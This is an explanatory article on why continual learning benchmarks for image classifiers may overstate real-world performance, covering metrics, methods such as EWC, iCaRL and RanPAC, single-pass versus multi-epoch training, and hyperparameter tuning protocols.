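# Why continual learning benchmarks may overstate real-world performance: offline data access, unbounded memory and homogeneous tasks

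## How a continual learning benchmark produces its score

Continual learning means training one model on data whose distribution changes over time, while preserving what the model learned earlier. In most machine learning, engineers instead collect a complete dataset, shuffle it and train on all of it together. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that when new data arrive later, practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data, despite the computation this requires. A method that could learn from the new data alone would avoid most of that computation. It would also help where the old data no longer exist, for example in a hospital that has to delete patient records.

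Researchers compare continual learning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed test procedures that produce a score. Most benchmarks split an ordinary image-classification dataset into a sequence of tasks. CIFAR-100, a common choice, has 100 classes of small colour photographs, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. Researchers divide the classes into ten groups of ten, and each group, with its training images, is a task. The model trains on the ten tasks in order. During each task, it has no access to the training images from earlier tasks, apart from a small store that some methods keep.

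A high continual learning benchmark score may overstate how well a system performs in real use. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to three conditions that benchmarks usually allow without stating them: repeated training on stored data, memory that is not fully counted, and tasks made up of related classes.

### Forgetting, measured on CIFAR-100

The standard procedure goes back to Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), who found no agreed protocol and proposed one in *iCaRL*. They put the classes in a fixed random order, trained the model on one batch of classes at a time, and after each batch tested it on the test images of every class seen so far. Training within a batch was ordinary, with 70 epochs (full passes over the training data) on CIFAR-100.

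Plain fine-tuning, which simply continues training the same network on each new task, gives very poor results. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning*, measured its accuracy at 90.80% after the first task, 40.75% after the second and 9.09% after the tenth. The final figure is about what a network would get if it recognised 91% of the images from the ten newest classes and none from the other ninety. Rebuffi and colleagues saw this pattern in their fine-tuned network, which gave every test image a label from the last batch of classes. The same network reached 68.6% when they trained it on all 100 classes at once. This is called joint training, the usual reference for what a model could achieve, and the result shows that the network was large enough to learn all the classes.

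This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error on the current images. That error doesn't include the old classes, so the weights move away from the values those classes needed. According to Van de Ven and colleagues, McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that these adjustments do not cancel out, and chose the word "catastrophic" because the networks forgot so much more than people do. Some researchers in the 1980s had expected the damage to be mild because many small adjustments might cancel out.

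### What the model has to decide at test time

The same ten tasks can make an easy or a hard test, depending on what the model has to work out. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three scenarios. In task-incremental learning, the model knows which task a test image comes from and chooses only among that task's classes. In domain-incremental learning, every task has the same possible answers but the inputs change, such as when a car learns to drive in sun and later in snow, and the model isn't told which task it faces. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, and the model must choose among all classes seen so far without knowing the task. For example, a model that learned cats and dogs first and cows and horses later must also tell a cat from a cow.

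They ran ten-task CIFAR-100 in all three ways, using a network whose early layers they had trained on a related dataset. One of the methods was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to important weights. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Scenario | Choice at test time | No protection | EWC | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 10 classes of a known task | 61.43 | 76.34 | 78.78 |
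| Domain-incremental | 10 labels shared by all tasks | 18.42 | 21.65 | 46.85 |
| Class-incremental | all 100 classes | 7.71 | 8.24 | 49.78 |

EWC scores nearly perfectly with task labels but hardly better than using no continual learning method without them. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest this is because a method that only preserves old knowledge never compares classes from different tasks. Li and colleagues work mostly in the class-incremental scenario.

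### Last accuracy, average accuracy and forgetting

Write $A_{t,j}$ for the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $t$. The mean over the tasks seen so far is

$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} A_{t,j}.$$

With $T$ tasks in all, last accuracy is $A_T$, the mean over all tasks after the final one. Average accuracy is the mean of the successive values, $\overline{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t$. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, added a measure of forgetting. For each earlier task it takes the best accuracy the model ever had on that task before the final stage and subtracts the accuracy at the end:

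$$f_j = \max_{l<T} A_{l,j} - A_{T,j}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} f_j.$$

An invented run with three tasks shows how the numbers relate.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.90 |
| Task 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – | 0.70 |
| Task 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Last accuracy is 0.55. Average accuracy is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.55) / 3, or about 0.72. Accuracy has fallen by 0.60 on task 1 and 0.30 on task 2, so forgetting, the average of the two drops, is 0.45.

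Average accuracy is well above last accuracy because the early rows count as much as the late ones, and in the early rows the model has few classes to choose from and little to forget. For example, the ten accuracies that Zhou and colleagues list for plain fine-tuning average about 26%, although the last is 9%. Chaudhry and colleagues instead use "average accuracy" for $A_t$, the mean over tasks at one moment, so readers have to check which measure a table reports.

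Low forgetting can also mean that the model learned little in the first place. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore define intransigence as a jointly trained model's accuracy on the newest task minus the continual learner's. Zhou and colleagues report both measures for iCaRL and BiC, which both store old images. BiC also corrects the network's bias towards new classes. On ten-task CIFAR-100, their last accuracies are almost equal, at 49.52% for iCaRL and 50.79% for BiC. But iCaRL forgets 33 points and learns new tasks slightly better than the joint model, whereas BiC forgets 17 points and falls 14 points short of the joint model on new tasks.

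### How the methods resist forgetting

EWC, from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, adds a penalty on weight change. When the network has learned task A and moves on to task B, training minimises

$$E(w) = E_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i m_i\,(w_i - v_i)^2.$$

Here $E_B$ is the error on task B, $w_i$ is a weight, $v_i$ is its value at the end of task A, $m_i$ is an estimate of how much that weight mattered for task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that mattered more.

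Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. Before training on a new task, LwF records the old network's outputs for the new images. Training then penalises the updated network when its outputs for the old classes differ from the recorded ones, so the method needs no old images.

Replay methods keep old images. iCaRL stores up to 2,000 of them in a replay buffer, or 20 per class once the model has seen all 100 classes, and mixes them into the training data for each new task. It also uses distillation. To label a test image, it compares the image's features (the network's internal description of it) with the average features of each class's stored examples and picks the closest class.

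The gradient is the direction in which training would move the network's weights. Gradient projection memory (GPM) removes the part of the gradient that would interfere with the features of earlier tasks, and the network learns the new task using the directions that remain.

These four are usually from-scratch methods, meaning the network starts from random weights. L2P ("learning to prompt") and RanPAC are pretrained-model methods, which start from a network already trained on a large dataset, and both keep that network frozen. L2P trains only a classifier and a small set of prompts, which are learned vectors fed in with the image to steer the frozen network. RanPAC passes the network's features through a layer of fixed random weights and computes a classifier from running statistics of each class, so new tasks do not overwrite old ones through repeated weight updates.

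Whether a method starts from a pretrained network matters a good deal in score comparisons. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, L2P scored 83.39% after the last task of ten-task CIFAR-100, far above iCaRL. But L2P started from a pretrained network with about 86 million weights, while iCaRL trained a network with under half a million weights from scratch.

### The three assumptions and the meaning of "overstate"

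Li and colleagues call their first condition offline data accessibility, the assumption that the whole dataset for the current task is available at once. The model can then train on it for many epochs; iCaRL, for example, trains for 70. They contrast this with robots and sensors whose data arrive only once and must be processed immediately, and with privacy rules that forbid companies from storing the data users send.

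The assumption of unregulated memory resources is about what a method may store. Li and colleagues argue that papers compare accuracy and treat memory as secondary, although the methods store very different things: iCaRL keeps images, EWC keeps a record of past weights and L2P keeps prompts. A limit of 2,000 images does not restrict a method that stores no images.

Intra-task semantic homogeneity is the assumption that the classes within a task are related, for instance all vehicles or all handwritten digits. The model might then use the task's common theme as a shortcut instead of learning each class. CIFAR-100 fits this description only loosely because Rebuffi and colleagues shuffled the classes, so one task can easily contain largely unrelated ones. Li and colleagues still count it as homogeneous because all its classes come from a single dataset, which is a much weaker condition than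 the classes resembling one another.

They conclude that the assumptions often "overestimate the real-world applicability" of methods. This could mean that scores are too high, which can be checked by running the same method with and without each assumption. It could also mean that the ranking is wrong, so that the best method on the benchmark does worse than another under stricter conditions. Scores can be inflated without affecting the ranking, for instance if every method would lose twenty points under stricter conditions. Or it could mean that benchmark results are a poor predictor of performance in deployment. This is the hardest to establish, because a stricter benchmark may be no closer to actual use than a lenient one. For example, a hospital that may keep this week's scans and train on them overnight has offline access to its current data. The large drops that Li and colleagues report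 for many methods come from image benchmarks, and are much more direct evidence about scores and rankings than about deployment.

Farquhar and Gal (2018) had already made similar complaints in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, arguing that common tests made methods like EWC look better than they were. They objected to giving each task its own set of outputs, supplying task labels at test time, using sequences of only two tasks and allowing unlimited retraining on old tasks. They also objected to Permuted MNIST, which makes new tasks by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits, because the scrambled images look like nothing the model has seen. In real use, they argued, new inputs resemble old ones enough to cause confident mistakes.

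Their experiment split the ten digits into five tasks of two. When each task had separate outputs, all the methods did about equally well. With one shared set of outputs, EWC and a related method without stored data got only the most recent task right, while a method that generated imitations of old images for replay stayed close to perfect. The easier test had therefore hidden a large difference between methods, distorting their ranking as well as their scores. Another practice on their list, letting the model cycle through the tasks several times, did less harm, since the weak methods still did badly. The paper includes limits on memory and computing time only as additional wishes, and its core requirements allow training on the current task for any number of epochs.

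## Many epochs on stored data compared with a single pass

Most class-incremental benchmarks also set no limit on the number of epochs for the current task, and researchers usually train for many. In the single-pass online setting, images arrive in small batches and the network trains on each batch once. It can train on an image again only if the method has stored that image within its memory limit.

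### The two training loops

Write $\theta$ for all the weights of the network, $D_t$ for the training images of task $t$, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta; B)$ for the average error on a batch of images $B$. Both loops use the same update, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; B).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The offline loop for task $t$ runs as follows.

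1. Start from the weights $\theta_{t-1}$ that the previous task left behind.
2. Shuffle $D_t$ and cut it into batches of $b$ images.
3. Update the weights once on each batch. This completes one epoch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $E$ epochs, usually lowering $\eta$ on a fixed schedule. The final weights are $\theta_t$.

If the task has $n$ images, the network makes $E \lceil n/b \rceil$ updates and processes $E n$ images, counting repeats.

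In the single-pass loop, as Li and colleagues define it, the task's data are a stream of small batches $B_{t,1}, \dots, B_{t,K_t}$, and the weights change after each one. With plain gradient steps this gives

$$\theta_{t,k} = \theta_{t,k-1} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_{t,k-1}; B_{t,k}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K_t,$$

where $\theta_{t,0} = \theta_{t-1}$ and the weights after the last batch are $\theta_t$. For each batch, the loop has four steps.

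1. Receive the new images.
2. If the method has a replay buffer, draw some stored images and add them to the batch.
3. Update the weights.
4. Store some of the new images or none, and discard the rest.

Each task in ten-task CIFAR-100 has 5,000 training images. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) uses a common offline recipe of 170 epochs with batches of 128, which takes 40 updates per epoch and 6,800 per task. A single pass with batches of ten takes 500 updates. The offline recipe therefore gives the network 13.6 times as many updates and shows it each image 170 times instead of once.

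Other offline recipes use fewer or more epochs. *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (2020) uses 70 epochs for each new CIFAR-100 task, and *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019), which introduced BiC, uses 250. The table shows each recipe applied to the same 5,000 images, without replay.

| Recipe | Epochs | Batch size | Updates | Images processed |
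|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Comprehensive Study* | 70 | 128 | 2,800 | 350,000 |
| *A Model or 603 Exemplars* | 170 | 128 | 6,800 | 850,000 |
| *Large Scale Incremental Learning* | 250 | 128 | 10,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Single pass | 1 | 10 | 500 | 5,000 |

Replay raises these numbers. An offline method that mixes 2,000 stored images into every epoch makes 9,350 updates under the 170-epoch recipe. A single-pass method that adds ten stored images to each batch of ten new ones processes 10,000 images but still makes 500 updates.

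The learning-rate schedule is also designed for a long training run. In the 170-epoch recipe, the rate starts at 0.1, falls to 0.01 after 80 epochs and falls again after 150, so that the network changes quickly at first and then settles. The first reduction comes after 3,200 updates, so a single pass on the same schedule would end while the network was still taking its largest steps.

### The origin of the single-pass protocol

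The single-pass protocol goes back to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They objected that most earlier work used a few large tasks, made several passes over each, and reported only average performance. They wanted a setting closer to human learning, with many small tasks, one look at each example, and separate measures of forgetting and transfer between tasks. Their version of CIFAR-100 had 20 tasks of 2,500 images, and the network received ten images at a time. It was easier than the class-incremental scenario in one respect, because the network was told which task each test image came from.

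The same paper introduced GEM (gradient episodic memory), which stores old images and adjusts each update so that it should not increase the error on them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested the effect of extra passes by varying the number of epochs on 20 tasks, each showing handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 5 epochs |
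|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no protection | 53 | 49 | 43 |
| EWC | 55 | 59 | 61 |
| GEM | 86 | 88 | 89 |
| Joint training | 83 | 87 | 89 |

More epochs helped EWC and GEM, which protect old knowledge. The unprotected network got worse, because every extra pass over the newest task moved its weights further from what the older tasks needed. Training for many epochs therefore favours methods that can retain old classes throughout, so a benchmark that allows it may hide how much a method depends on the extra passes.

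### What a single pass does to the scores

Li and colleagues ran 19 methods, one of them in two versions, for one epoch with batches of ten on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet-R. TinyImageNet and ImageNet-R have 200 classes each, and ImageNet-R consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The table gives last accuracy in per cent for six methods. ER-ACE, a replay method for data streams, compares new images only with the classes present in the incoming batch.

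| Method | Starting point | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | random weights | 10.00 | 5.27 | 5.00 | 1.52 |
| BiC | random weights | 27.62 | 5.97 | 2.23 | 1.07 |
| iCaRL | random weights | 42.78 | 16.16 | 10.54 | 2.98 |
| ER-ACE | random weights | 48.35 | 24.71 | 20.62 | 7.39 |
| L2P | pretrained network | 87.61 | 79.07 | 82.47 | 62.78 |
| RanPAC | pretrained network | 94.42 | 88.14 | 84.09 | 69.70 |

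EWC's 10% on CIFAR-10 is chance level, and it was identical in every run, as happens when a network gives every image the same label. BiC's 2.23% on TinyImageNet is only slightly above the 0.5% expected from guessing.

These figures show how the methods do in a single pass, but not how much the single pass cost them. Li and colleagues also reproduced every method in the setting of its original paper, and those results can serve as the comparison. The two sets of runs match only in part:

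- **Dataset.** The table of reproductions names no dataset, but every split in it covers 100 classes. Its L2P score of 82.85% is also close to the 83.39% that Zhou and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100.
- **Task split.** The reproductions use anything from 2 to 50 tasks. Li and colleagues do not give the split for the single-pass runs.
- **Buffer.** The reproductions store 2,000 images for iCaRL and BiC and 10,000 for ER-ACE. The size in the single-pass runs is again missing.
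- **Metric.** Some reproductions report last accuracy and others average accuracy, so each row below uses one metric for both figures.

The table compares results on CIFAR-100. WA is a replay method that, like BiC, corrects the bias towards new classes. ER-AML is a variant of ER-ACE, and DualPrompt is a successor to L2P. MoE-Adapter4CL adds small trainable modules to a pretrained network.

| Method | Metric | Tasks in original setting | Original setting | Single pass | Change |
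|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | average | 10 | 44.88 | 13.53 | −31.35 |
| iCaRL | average | 10 | 63.67 | 19.74 | −43.93 |
| WA | last | 10 | 51.62 | 9.52 | −42.10 |
| BiC | last | 5 | 54.09 | 5.97 | −48.12 |
| EWC | last | 10 | 10.95 | 5.27 | −5.68 |
| ER-ACE | last | 20 | 26.04 | 24.71 | −1.33 |
| ER-AML | last | 20 | 18.07 | 21.67 | +3.60 |
| L2P | last | 10 | 82.85 | 79.07 | −3.78 |
| DualPrompt | last | 10 | 83.22 | 76.22 | −7.00 |
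| RanPAC | last | 10 | 91.83 | 88.14 | −3.69 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | last | 10 | 78.91 | 79.42 | +0.51 |

ER-ACE's small drop probably does not measure the effect of losing offline access. Li and colleagues took their single-pass setting, one epoch with batches of ten, from the papers that introduced ER-ACE and OCM, another replay method for streams. The original-setting figures for ER-ACE and ER-AML are therefore almost certainly single-pass results already. The two results for each method still differ, by 1.33 points for ER-ACE, 3.60 for ER-AML and 2.71 for OCM (43.91% and 41.20%). Differences in buffer or task split can apparently move a score by three or four points. The drops for L2P and RanPAC are about that size, so they may have little to do with the single pass. The drops for iCaRL, WA and BiC are more than ten times as large, so a mismatch in the setup is unlikely to account for most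 of them.

Li and colleagues reproduced GPM at 74.43% and measured 13.40% in a single pass, but the reproduction supplied task labels at test time. In the experiment by van de Ven and colleagues, EWC lost almost all of its advantage without task labels, so GPM's drop probably reflects both the loss of labels and the switch to a single pass. The same applies to two related methods, TRGP and API.

Li and colleagues do not report the learning rates for the single-pass runs either. If they kept the rates that suited many epochs and large batches, part of the drop comes from unsuitable settings, and tuning each method for a single pass would reduce it.

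Training in a single pass changes the ranking of methods as well as their scores, at least among methods trained from scratch. In offline tests by Zhou and colleagues, BiC and iCaRL score almost the same, but in a single pass on CIFAR-100, iCaRL scores nearly three times as high as BiC. The ranking of methods that use pretrained models changes less. RanPAC leads on CIFAR-100 in both settings, and only L2P, DualPrompt and MoE-Adapter4CL, which are near the bottom, change places.

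### Why some methods lose so much more than others

A network that starts from random weights must learn from each task both the features that distinguish kinds of images, such as edges, textures and shapes, and a classifier that turns those features into labels. Features take many updates to form. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse of the from-scratch methods mainly to underfitting, meaning that the network never learns the current classes well. They also point to forgetting within a task, since the network can lose what it learned from early batches while it trains on later ones. An offline network recovers from this by repeatedly returning to the early batches.

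BiC is an extreme example of a method that depends on long training. Its original recipe trains on each new CIFAR-100 task for 250 epochs and lowers the learning rate three times. Training for a single pass cuts the number of updates from about 10,000 to 500.

EWC lost little accuracy because it scored only 10.95% in its original setting, no better than a network that knows only the last ten classes. Its chance-level result on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of offline access, although Li and colleagues use it as an example of the collapse.

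L2P and RanPAC keep a pretrained network frozen, so the features exist before the first task begins. L2P trains 46,080 prompt parameters plus a classifier, whereas iCaRL trains a whole network of 472,756 weights. RanPAC needs each image only once to update its running class statistics, so a second pass would add nothing. But the frozen network was trained offline for a long time on a large stored dataset before the benchmark started, so the single-pass rule restricts only the learning that came afterwards.

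Li and colleagues count OCM among the pretrained-model methods in their single-pass results, but their reproduction uses a ResNet-18, a conventional and much smaller image network. OCM scores 2.12% on ImageNet-R, in line with the from-scratch methods. If OCM is counted as one of them, the best from-scratch result on CIFAR-100 rises from ER-ACE's 24.71% to OCM's 41.20%, still about 30 points below the weakest pretrained-model method, RAPF, at 71.54%.

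The accuracy lost by training in a single pass also depends on how hard the images are. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, trained small networks from scratch on split-MNIST, the ten handwritten digits in five tasks of two, with a buffer of 1,000 images. With one epoch per task instead of five, plain replay's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.6%, and ER-ACE's from 90.2% to 88.5%. Digits are simple enough for a small network to learn in one pass. The large drops on CIFAR-100 therefore show that from-scratch methods need many passes when the images are difficult, not that replay in general fails on a stream.

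Pretrained-model methods differ more on a harder dataset. On ImageNet-R in a single pass, MoE-Adapter4CL scores 86.59% and DualPrompt 62.76%, although on CIFAR-100 they are only three points apart. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should test such methods on datasets like ImageNet-R.

### Choosing settings by running the whole sequence

A benchmark can also give offline access before the reported run begins. Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that the researcher fixes and training does not change, such as the learning rate or the strength $\lambda$ of EWC's penalty. The usual way to choose them is a grid search. The researcher trains a fresh network on the complete sequence of tasks for each combination of settings, measures the final accuracy, and keeps the best combination:

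$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\; A_T(h),$$

where $A_T(h)$ is the last accuracy with settings $h$. The researcher then reports the accuracy of $h^{*}$ on the same sequence. This needs data from task $T$ before the network has started on task 1. In deployment, the later tasks do not exist yet, and nobody can go back to the beginning with a better $\lambda$.

Even a strict single-pass benchmark can allow repeated passes over the data during tuning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato showed each example to the network once, but they chose the settings by grid search and reported the best result for each method. For EWC, the grid had seven learning rates and ten penalty strengths, so choosing the settings took up to 70 runs through the stream.

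According to *A continual learning survey* (2019), a grid search with validation data from all tasks breaks the rule against access to earlier tasks and may give overoptimistic results. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) rejects the possible defence that this is acceptable because the network never trains on the validation images, but it still uses grid searches for the competing methods to give them the best possible chance.

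In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) proposed a separate stream of tasks for tuning, which they created by splitting a sequence of 20 tasks into two parts. A-GEM is a faster version of GEM that checks each update against the average error on stored images instead of checking every old task separately.

1. For each combination of settings, make one pass through the first three tasks.
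2. Choose the combination with the best average accuracy on those three tasks.
3. Reset the network and discard everything it learned.
4. Train on the other 17 tasks with the chosen settings, showing each image once, and report accuracy on those 17 only.

Chaudhry and colleagues tune hyperparameters on the first three tasks of their version of CIFAR-100, which contain 15 classes, and test on the other 85 classes. They argue that a practitioner will often have some similar tasks to practise on, but the procedure still assumes that the later tasks resemble the first three. A model also has less to forget over three tasks than over 17, so a penalty strength that works well on the short stream may be too weak for the long one.

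*A continual learning survey* proposes a way to tune hyperparameters without a separate stream. For each new task, the researcher first finds the learning rate that works best on that task alone. The researcher then sets the method's protection against forgetting to its highest value, trains, and lowers the protection step by step if it prevents the network from learning the task. This requires no data from other tasks, but the current task's data must remain available offline for repeated training runs.

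Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tuned published methods on one dataset and tested them on another. They name several well-known papers, including those that introduced BiC and WA, whose results came from settings tuned directly on the test data. In their own protocol, both datasets have the same number of tasks and classes per task. For each method, they drew 30 random combinations of settings and ran each on five different class orders, for 150 runs through the tuning sequence. They then applied the best combination to the second dataset without further changes. The study took more than 8,000 runs.

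Nine of the methods started from random weights. Cha and Cho tuned them on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photo dataset, and tested them on 100 others. On the tuning classes, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their papers had reported. On the test classes, three of the newest, FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, did worse than the older WA, BiC and PODNet. BEEF's training also collapsed in some runs. DER, a 2021 method that enlarges the network for every task, ranked near the top on both sets of classes. With other pairs of datasets, DER again beat the newer methods in most cases.

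The pretrained-model methods gave a similar result. When Cha and Cho tuned on photographs of bird species, RanPAC and the newer EASE performed about equally well. With the same settings, EASE did much worse than RanPAC on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. CODA-Prompt, the newest prompt method in the test, scored almost the same as the older L2P on ImageNet-R. RanPAC was best in most comparisons, but its accuracy varied widely between runs in some cases where the tuning and test data were very different.

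Cha and Cho conclude that the usual protocol significantly overestimates what methods can do. Their strongest evidence is that the ranking of methods changes between similar datasets. The gap between tuning and test accuracy is not a direct measure of inflation, because one dataset's classes can be harder than the other's, but a difference in difficulty makes a change in ranking much harder to explain. Their protocol is still generous, because it assumes that a practitioner knows in advance how many tasks will come and how many classes each will have.

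### Accuracy while the stream is still running

Last accuracy and average accuracy both measure performance at the ends of tasks, after an offline learner has finished all its epochs. If a system has to give answers while it learns, its accuracy in the middle of a task also matters.

Chaudhry and colleagues measure how fast a network learns. Let $Z_b$ be the accuracy on a new task after the network has trained on $b$ batches of it, averaged over all tasks. Their learning curve area is the mean of these values over the first $\beta$ batches, including the value before training starts:

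$$\mathrm{LCA}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta+1}\sum_{b=0}^{\beta} Z_b.$$

Two methods with the same final accuracy can score very differently on this measure if one needs ten batches to learn a task and the other needs hundreds. The measure covers only the task being learned, so it does not reflect changes in accuracy on old classes during that training.

Zhang and colleagues compared training with and without "offline" pauses. They use the term more narrowly than Li and colleagues do, to mean a pause in which the network takes no new images and trains only on its replay buffer. Their main runs still make five passes over each task. In the version with pauses, the network trains on new images for an epoch, then replays 20 batches of 256 stored images. In the version without pauses, it replays 16 stored images alongside every 16 new ones. Replay alongside new images changes only connections that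 the current images do not use, and units that have just been active are left out of the next batch. The aim is to strengthen old knowledge without disturbing the network's current answers.

On split-MNIST the two versions finished fairly close, at 91.6% without pauses and about 89% with them. On another held-out part of the data, the difference shrank to 0.3 points when both used networks of the same size. Zhang and colleagues also measured three things during the stream. Online accuracy is the share of each incoming batch that the network labels correctly before training on it. Worst accuracy is the lowest accuracy on all classes seen so far, tested every 50 batches. The stability gap is the drop in accuracy on old tasks from just before a new task begins to the lowest point in the next thousand batches, averaged over the task switches.

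| Replay schedule | Online accuracy | Worst accuracy | Stability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pauses | 87.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| During the stream, protected connections | 97.7 | 66.2 | 1.5 |
| During the stream, ordinary replay | 97.5 | 72.6 | 3.3 |
| None | 91.3 | 18.7 | 51.8 |

The network with pauses ended only about three points behind, but after a typical task switch its accuracy on the old digits fell by 38 points until the next pause restored it. A user who asked about an old digit before that pause would often have received a wrong answer. Ordinary replay during the stream avoided most of this drop and had the highest minimum accuracy of the four, so the improvement comes mainly from spreading replay through the stream instead of saving it for a pause, and does not depend on the new method.

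Online accuracy can also be misleading. The network without replay scored 91.3%, better than the one with pauses, although it forgot nearly everything. On split-MNIST, each incoming batch contains only the two digits of the current task, so a network can do well on the next batch while remembering none of the earlier ones.

The number of passes matters in this test too. With one epoch per task, the network with pauses gets only one pause per task, and its final accuracy fell to 76.9%. The version without pauses stayed at 91.8%. However, it took longer to train, at 8.8 minutes against 1.4 in the five-epoch runs. It also trailed ER-ACE by two to three points on CIFAR-10, so its lead on digits may not carry over to harder images.

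An operator can avoid some of the drop by keeping the old network in service while a copy trains on the new task. Users then never use the half-trained network, but the service can't recognise the new classes until training ends. A hospital that retrains overnight may accept that delay, but a household robot can't wait for 170 epochs if it has to use a new object as soon as its owner introduces it.

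## What a single-pass test measures: forgetting, underfitting and speed

iCaRL's 16% after a single pass over CIFAR-100 has two possible explanations. The network may have learned the early classes and lost them, or it may never have learned them. Researchers designed these benchmarks to measure forgetting, so a low score means something different in each case. Single-pass tests also ignore how long a method spends on each batch, although a deployed system may have to keep up with its data.

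### Low scores without forgetting

In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) accept that showing each image once may be closer to real use. But they argue against single-epoch tests on difficult images, because the network gets so few updates that it underfits, and the test results don't distinguish underfitting from forgetting. In their main experiments, they trained for one epoch per task on handwritten digits, 50 on CIFAR-10 and 100 on TinyImageNet.

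Accuracy after a single pass can be low because of underfitting, even in joint training, where the network has no earlier tasks to forget. In one experiment, a jointly trained network reached only 56.74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one epoch, against 92.20% after 50 epochs. On TinyImageNet, it reached 19.37% after one epoch, against 59.99% after 100.

They also ran three replay methods for one epoch per task. Plain experience replay (ER) mixes stored images into each new batch. FDR also penalises the network when its outputs for stored images drift from those it gave at the end of earlier tasks. DER++, which Buzzega and colleagues introduced, records the network's outputs when it stores an image and later trains on both those outputs and the correct label. DER++ is unrelated to the DER that Cha and Cho tested. The table gives last accuracy in per cent.

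| Dataset | Stored images | ER | FDR | DER++ | Joint training, 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 37.64 | 21.22 | 41.93 | 56.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 45.22 | 21.06 | 48.04 | 56.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,120 | 50.28 | 20.57 | 53.31 | 56.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 5.98 | 4.87 | 6.35 | 19.37 |
| TinyImageNet | 500 | 8.39 | 4.76 | 8.65 | 19.37 |
| TinyImageNet | 5,120 | 16.04 | 4.96 | 16.41 | 19.37 |

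After a single epoch, the last accuracies of ER and DER++ differ by less than half a point on TinyImageNet and by three to four points on CIFAR-10. In the 50-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, ER forgot 45 points and DER++ forgot 22. Forgetting and last accuracy are different measures, but the single-epoch scores barely indicate that DER++ protects old classes far better than ER.

### Dividing the gap into two parts

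Single-pass joint training can serve as a middle reference between the offline ideal and the continual learner. Write $J_E$ for the accuracy of joint training after $E$ epochs, $J_1$ for its accuracy after one epoch, and $C_1$ for the last accuracy of a continual learner that sees each task once. Then

$$J_E - C_1 = (J_E - J_1) + (J_1 - C_1).$$

The first part is underfitting, since its two terms both come from shuffled data and differ only in the number of epochs. The second part is the loss from learning the classes in sequence, since its two terms both come from a single pass.

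For DER++ with 500 stored images on CIFAR-10, the total gap is 92.20 − 48.04 = 44.16 points. Underfitting accounts for 92.20 − 56.74 = 35.46 points, and sequential learning accounts for the other 56.74 − 48.04 = 8.70. The table shows the same calculation for all three methods with 500 stored images.

| Dataset | Method | Whole gap | Underfitting | Sequential learning | Underfitting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
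| CIFAR-10 | ER | 46.98 | 35.46 | 11.52 | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | FDR | 71.14 | 35.46 | 35.68 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | DER++ | 44.16 | 35.46 | 8.70 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | ER | 51.60 | 40.62 | 10.98 | 79% |
| TinyImageNet | FDR | 55.23 | 40.62 | 14.61 | 74% |
| TinyImageNet | DER++ | 51.34 | 40.62 | 10.72 | 79% |

At least three quarters of the gap for ER and DER++ comes from underfitting. FDR, however, gets 21% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what a network would get if it recognised only the last two of the ten classes, and a larger buffer doesn't improve it. A single-pass test can therefore still reveal that a method forgets nearly everything.

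Joint training for one epoch is not a strict upper limit. In the rotated-digits test by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, GEM scored 86% after one epoch and joint training scored 83%. A replay method trains on its stored images repeatedly even when the stream passes once. If ER replays one stored image for every new one, it draws from a 500-image buffer 50,000 times during one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

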